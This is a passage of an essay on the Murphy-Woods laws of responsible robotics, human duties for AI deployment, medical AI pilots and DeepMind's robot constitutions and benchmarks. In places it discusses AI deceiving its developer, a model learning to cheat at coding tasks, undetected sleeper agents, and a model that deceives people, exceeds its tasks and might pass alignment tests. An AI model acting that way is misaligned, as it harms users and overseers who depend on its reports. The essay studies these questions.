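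This is very close to the first Murphy-Woods law, which Johnson and Noorman quote. They group the laws with other rules meant to encourage people to allocate responsibility clearly, such as those from Miller's group. Their description is a little muddled because they call responsiveness the central idea but illustrate it with the law on deployment, which does not mention responsiveness.

Johnson and Noorman disagree with Matthias about how free people are to refuse learning machines. Matthias thought most citizens would find it unacceptable to do without them, so society as a whole takes the risk and no individual can fairly be held responsible. Johnson and Noorman reply that "society" consists of people who make particular choices, such as funding, approving or buying a machine. I find their reply persuasive for a hospital robot, where each of these people could have asked for more testing,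 but less so where a buyer has no realistic alternative, which is the situation Matthias had in mind for air traffic or a nuclear power plant.

Johnson and Noorman also want to extend duties beyond developers and users to managers, financiers, policymakers, journalists and the public. In their example of a hospital robot that provides remote care, the engineers must test the robot, the hospital must train the staff who run it, and whoever handles the purchase must check that it will not clash with the hospital's other procedures. They ask people to settle these duties early, because the design may later rule out some ways of assigning responsibility. They also warn against using the word "autonomous" loosely. A drone that can land itself on an aircraft carrier may still need an operator to monitor it, and calling it "autonomous" makes that operator easy to forget.

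In practice, the "human" in the first Murphy-Woods law could be just the last person in the chain. The commentary is broader, because operational morality also covers the people who commission robots, and Murphy and Woods call on funding agencies to pay for more research on legal concerns. But they give managers and financiers no specific duties, so Johnson and Noorman's addition is an improvement. Matthias seems to have moved in this direction too, since he told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

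A draft document submitted to the European Parliament in May 2016 took the opposite course, proposing to treat the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" with "specific rights and obligations", partly to deal with legal liability. Gunkel reports that the proposal did not pass as originally written. An electronic person could have compensated an injured patient if somebody had first given it money or insurance, but it could not have taken part in the cycle of accountability that Murphy and Woods describe. Its maker could also have shifted blame onto it, which is what the British drafters had feared.

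Wallach and Allen, whose book provoked the essay, do not seem to have published a reply. The post about the essay on the blog Moral Machines drew no comments. Gunkel quotes a 2015 book in which Wallach still argues for "functionally moral" machines that can make ethical determinations with little or no understanding of what they are doing.

### AI safety writers

People who worried about far more capable AI shared Murphy and Woods's low opinion of Asimov's laws. The Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had responded to the film *I, Robot* with an event and a website called "Three Laws Unsafe", which Murphy and Woods mention in their essay. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a long survey of proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) briefly dismiss Asimov's laws, writing that they are too ambiguous to implement and would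 contradict each other in many situations if defined precisely. One of the ten works they cite against Asimov appears to be Murphy and Woods's essay, but they do not mention the alternative laws in that passage.

AI safety writers seem to have had little else to say about the Murphy-Woods laws in this period. The most likely explanation is that they wanted to know how to build a powerful machine that would act safely even when nobody could control it, and a rule about who is responsible does not solve that problem. They did give some attention to duties on people. Sotala and Yampolskiy count regulation among the most promising approaches for the medium term, but in the long term they put more hope in machines that learn human values or have human-like minds.

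Some of their general arguments nevertheless pose a problem for the Murphy-Woods laws. These writers expect people to have fewer chances to intervene as machines become more autonomous. Trading programs already act within fractions of a second, and the operators of some missile defence systems have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. A company or an army that slows its machines down to keep a human involved may lose to a rival that does not. The smooth transfer of control that the laws call for is of little use if the person who receives control has no time to act.

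Accountability can also weaken while a human remains formally in charge. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As the medical profession comes to trust it, doctors may begin to follow its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge. Following the program would also help them avoid blame. Murphy and Woods rely on people knowing that they may have to explain their decisions, but "I did what the system recommended" might become an acceptable explanation.

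Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) question a more basic assumption in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, which they presented in Tokyo in October 2009, a few months after the Murphy-Woods essay appeared. They argue that machine ethics typically deals with machines that are more capable than current systems but less capable than humans, are developed gradually, and operate within a human society. They think this describes the near future well and makes the problem much simpler, but that it might not hold for machines with human-level abilities or greater.

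These critics were targeting machine ethics, but Murphy and Woods make much the same assumption. A robot can be responsive only if it has a place among human roles, and a handover works only if someone can take control. Black boxes help only if people survive the accident and can still correct the machine, so learning from accidents is a poor plan for a system that could do irreversible damage.

The first law is less vulnerable to this objection because it applies before anyone deploys the machine. Murphy and Woods also ask for high professional standards in development and testing, and for network and physical security "even during development", which matters if a machine could cause harm before its release. But the law presupposes that suitable standards exist. It gives no guidance on whether developers should wait if nobody yet knows what a safe version of their machine would look like.

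## Human duties tested against more capable AI, 2024 to 2026

In *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, Hedlund and Persson (2024) kept Asimov's laws but addressed them to developers instead of robots. They then asked whether such duties would still work if machines became far more intelligent than people.

### Asimov's laws for developers

In the two Lund University researchers' version, "AI developers have a responsibility to see to it that" an algorithm does not injure people, obeys orders and protects itself. They also include the Zeroth Law, which Asimov added later to put the safety of humanity above everything else. By "developer" they mean anyone involved in developing the system.

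Hedlund and Persson first apply the laws to recommender algorithms, which choose what people see on social media and in search results. They argue that these algorithms give people such different views of the world that democratic debate suffers, and they count damage to democracy as harm to humanity. The Zeroth Law therefore requires the developer to ensure that two people who run the same search get the same recommendations. Some users would lose results that suited them, which might count as a harm under the First Law, but the Zeroth Law takes priority. They compare personalised results to the lies a mind-reading robot tells in one of Asimov's stories, which comfort people but hurt them more in the end.

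Hedlund and Persson had more trouble with obedience, because an algorithm that adapts to its users is in a sense obeying them, and some users are hackers. They therefore limited obedience to "authorised humans", meaning people who use the algorithm as intended, drawing on Murphy and Woods's idea that a robot's behaviour should fit people's roles. The developer has to work out how to distinguish these people from other users.

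This is a much narrower idea than responsiveness. Murphy and Woods wanted a robot to respond suitably to everyone it meets, including a hospital visitor with no authority over it, whereas Hedlund and Persson only sort people into those the machine obeys and those it doesn't. Their definition also makes the sorting difficult, because a developer who checks a person's password still can't know what that person is about to do.

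They also changed the law on self-protection, because a learning algorithm has no fixed version to protect. Their version requires the developer to preserve the algorithm "as it was intended" and build in limits on how far it can drift. Otherwise, a recommender might learn to promote the view that some groups of people are inferior.

Hedlund and Persson conclude that the revised laws work fairly well for today's algorithms, but much of this success comes from their assumptions. They do not test whether uniform search results would bring people's views closer together. They also write as if a single developer could switch off personalisation, but in a company that decision would probably belong to executives who profit from personalisation. The first Murphy-Woods law fits this case better because it concerns the decision to deploy.

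### When the developer cannot foresee what happens

Hedlund and Persson then imagine three kinds of superintelligent AI. One has no understanding of what it is doing, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything it can into paperclips. They think the developer's duty here stays the same in principle but becomes enormous in practice, because she has to express her intentions in a way the machine cannot misread.

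The duty is harder to uphold with an AI that merely acts as if it understands. The developer might start to delegate responsibility to it as she would to a colleague, or wrongly believe that it had followed her orders. She would no longer control it in any strong sense. Hedlund and Persson suggest that she could still be responsible because she supervises it, much as a parent is responsible for a small child. They take this weaker basis for responsibility from the philosophers Himmelreich and Köhler, who proposed it to avoid responsibility gaps.

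They think the duties fail for a conscious superintelligence. If the machine's intelligence grows faster and faster, the developer may lose track of it, and consciousness might emerge unintentionally. They argue that the developer could not foresee this and so could not take responsibility as the laws require. They would add a precautionary principle that limits or bans risky applications, though they admit that it is hard to apply to unpredictable machines. They also consider sharing responsibility with the AI, but then nobody would answer for the whole outcome, and the AI might deceive its human partner.

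A developer's inability to foresee harm does not settle whether she is responsible for it. She may be fairly blamed even for harm she can no longer prevent. A driver who falls asleep cannot steer, but most people would blame him for setting out exhausted. Likewise, a developer who cannot predict what her machine will do next may be able to predict that she will lose track of it, as Hedlund and Persson do. Johnson and Noorman made a similar reply to Matthias about ordinary learning machines, and it is stronger here because the possible harm is much greater.

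Hedlund and Persson also seem to abandon the idea of supervision where they most need it. Supervision was supposed to make a developer responsible for a machine she could not fully predict. They could answer that parents are less responsible for children who have grown up, and that no one could supervise a conscious superintelligence. But then the duty ends because the developer has lost her influence, which has little to do with consciousness. An unconscious paperclip machine could escape her influence just as quickly, so they are too relaxed in treating that case as a practical problem.

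A developer may still have a real excuse. She might have had no reason to expect a sudden jump in ability, or she might stop her own project and watch a competitor finish it, so that the harm happens even though she did her duty. But the precautionary principle that Hedlund and Persson fall back on is itself a duty on people, and it is close to the first Murphy-Woods law. Their scenarios mainly count against duties that a person must carry out while the machine is running.

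### Which premises of 2009 have expired

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that in 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws "are in English". Developers can now paste the laws in front of a request to an AI model. Models that handle both images and text can also interpret a scene and work out, for example, that a soft toy does not belong on a hot stove.

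Murphy and Woods's objections about perception and language are therefore mostly out of date. This makes their second law easier for a robot to follow, since it can now talk sensibly with a visitor who is in its way. It may still need to check a badge or password to identify a nurse.

Their accountability argument depends instead on people continuing to demand explanations from other people, and on the law continuing to treat the robot as a product. That legal premise has become firmer in Europe. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so the maker of a robot dog that learned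 to gallop could not escape liability merely because nobody had programmed the gallop.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. This leaves a narrow responsibility gap. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based claims, so a patient who wants to sue a hospital for carelessly using a machine that has no defect still depends largely on national law.

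More capable machines do cast doubt on a different assumption, that the person who receives control will do at least as well as the machine. Murphy and Woods never fully relied on it, as they accepted that some aircraft software should overrule the pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes such a system, which takes control of the F-16 fighter jet from the pilot to keep it from hitting the ground. The system has saved 13 pilots since 2014. But it acts only in one kind of emergency, later than a pilot normally would, and with a simple manoeuvre that pilots understand. Medicine is harder because a diagnostic system may be better than the physician across a range of cases.

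### Handing over to a physician

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reported that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and on 22% without. On emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

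Suppose the 83% and 36% applied to the same cases. The physician could then correct the machine in at most 17% of them, since it got the rest right. Even if she corrected the machine in all of those, it would be right and she would be wrong in 64% of cases. So when only one of them was right, it would be the machine at least 3.7 times as often as the physician. If the physician's own diagnosis always prevailed, most of the machine's benefit would be lost.

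These figures do not show that physicians should step aside. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle such cases. A general physician may be the wrong person to take over, but the test does not show whether a specialist should. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

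On a ward, someone still has to notice when a patient has misunderstood a question or a test result belongs to somebody else, and discuss with the patient whether a risky test is worth it. A physician can do this without being a better diagnostician than the system. Сизов reports that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models. A hospital that swaps the model is therefore in effect deploying a different machine, which it should also test again under the first Murphy-Woods law.

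Utah has gone further and let an AI issue prescriptions, though only for mild cases. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state had approved a system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments, starting at $4.99 a month. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne.

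For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. Hobbs and Li call this having a human "in the loop". The physician's duty is to decide about each patient, which she can do only if she has the time and information to disagree. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, so she might disagree about fewer than four of the 100, and it would be easy to start approving everything. Hobbs and Li describe how such complacency contributed to a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car, after which American investigators recommended that carmakers monitor whether drivers are paying attention.

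In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. The patient already has the prescription by the time the physician reviews it, so there is no longer a transfer of control over it. The physician's duty is now to find mistakes and contact the patient before much harm is done. This is reasonable for an acne cream, which a patient can usually stop using the next day, but would be a poor arrangement for a drug that could kill someone overnight.

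In the final stage, a physician reviews a weekly sample. Most patients will then have a prescription that no physician has looked at, so the reviewer cannot be responsible for each one as she was at the start. Her duty is to watch for patterns and raise the alarm. Responsibility for the other patients falls mostly on the people who chose the sample size, the permitted treatments and the conditions for stopping the pilot. The first two stages give them limited evidence for these choices. If the physician found no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and even after 500 reviews without a serious error it could be 0.6%.

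It is also unclear whether the pilot meets the highest legal standards, which the first Murphy-Woods law requires. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and she asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

The EU's AI Act sets out the overseer's duties more fully than Murphy and Woods do. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them. Those who deploy the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cannot make an overseer better than the machine at the task. The Act set August 2027 as the date the rules would start to apply to AI in medical devices, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay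 of up to a year.

Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution of Responsibility During the Usage of AI-Based Exoskeletons*, chose Asimov's laws over the Murphy-Woods laws for a robotic exoskeleton that helps stroke patients exercise. They reasoned that the robot "considers" itself a doctor and that a person makes the final decision. The second reason is a strange one for preferring Asimov, since the therapist's authority and the patient's consent fit naturally into the Murphy-Woods rule about roles.

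### Rules inside the machine

Google DeepMind researchers have meanwhile returned to giving rules to the robot. Sermanet and colleagues call these rules a "robot constitution", a text that developers place before each request to an AI model. The model then checks whether an instruction would violate the rules.

To generate such rules, the team had AI models add hazards, such as a small child or a chainsaw, to photographs of homes and offices. A model then wrote instructions that would be good or bad in each scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. The researchers also built test questions from American hospitals' injury reports and from ethical dilemmas. This collection is the ASIMOV Benchmark, which scores a model by how often it agrees with human judgments about which instructions are undesirable.

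For the companion test, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a model to recall decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to invent alternatives. The main scores come from 189 answers on which all the human raters agreed. There were only three raters, and leaving out disputed answers probably made the test easier. The robots and AIs in the original stories made the right choice 21.2% of the time.

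Both teams also ran the tests in an "adversary" mode, telling the model to treat good as bad but still follow its constitution strictly. All the scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model.

| Rules given to the model | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
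| Generated constitution with the best average | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Asimov's laws did better than their reputation among roboticists suggests, but the comparison with no rules overstates their benefit. Without a constitution, the researchers had to ask the model whether an instruction was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a rule. On the injury questions, Gemini did slightly worse with Asimov's laws (87.6%) than without any rules (89.7%). A strict reading of the first law could also stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient.

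The wording may matter less when the model already behaves well. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) had a small language model check its own answers against a version of Asimov's laws during training, and used the answers it judged unethical as examples of what to avoid. This kept the model from picking up broader bad behaviour while it learned to cheat at coding tasks. Replacing the laws with "what would Jesus do?" made almost no difference. The method was also tested on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, but did not detect it before the trigger appeared.

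These rules don't replace the deployer's duty, and their designers don't suggest that they do. Sermanet and colleagues write that "humans have the final say" and that people should review a constitution carefully before using it. A factory operator might want robots that freeze whenever someone comes near, while a hospital needs robots that can work among people. Choosing between these behaviors is part of the deployer's duty under the first Murphy-Woods law to prepare the robot and its surroundings for each other. A constitution can help the deployer meet this duty because inspectors can read it and, after an accident, ask which rule was missing.

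The constitution with the best average on each test is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Few hospital managers would read it properly, and fewer would notice a conflict between two of its rules. A 32-rule version with about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3% on the ASIMOV Benchmark, compared with 84.3% for the long one. A deployer who takes accountability seriously might reasonably accept the slightly lower score in exchange for a text that people can check.

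A constitution also cannot protect a robot from false information. If someone tells a robot to deliver a cake that is really a bomb, the rules don't help unless the robot has a trustworthy way to find out. Some of the generated rules tell the robot to ask a human supervisor when it meets an unfamiliar situation. This is a simple form of the transfer of control that Murphy and Woods wanted, and it only works if the deployer has provided a supervisor.

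### Deciding not to release

The decision to deploy a general AI model may matter more than any later handover, because a company can release the model to millions of people at once. Suppose that shortly before a planned release, a company runs alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company finds that the new model deceives people more often than the last one and goes beyond the tasks users give it, so it shelves the model.

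This is close to what the first Murphy-Woods law requires. The company can conclude that the model is not ready without foreseeing any particular accident. But it needs evidence of how the model behaves to make this decision, so duties on people depend on research on the machines themselves.

That evidence is least reliable where the duty matters most, because a model that was better at deception might pass the tests. In Hedlund and Persson's scenario, an AI similarly convinces its developer that it has followed orders. The developer would then have a better excuse, but the public would be no safer. If each company sets its own standards for such tests, one with looser standards might release the same model and believe it had met its duty.
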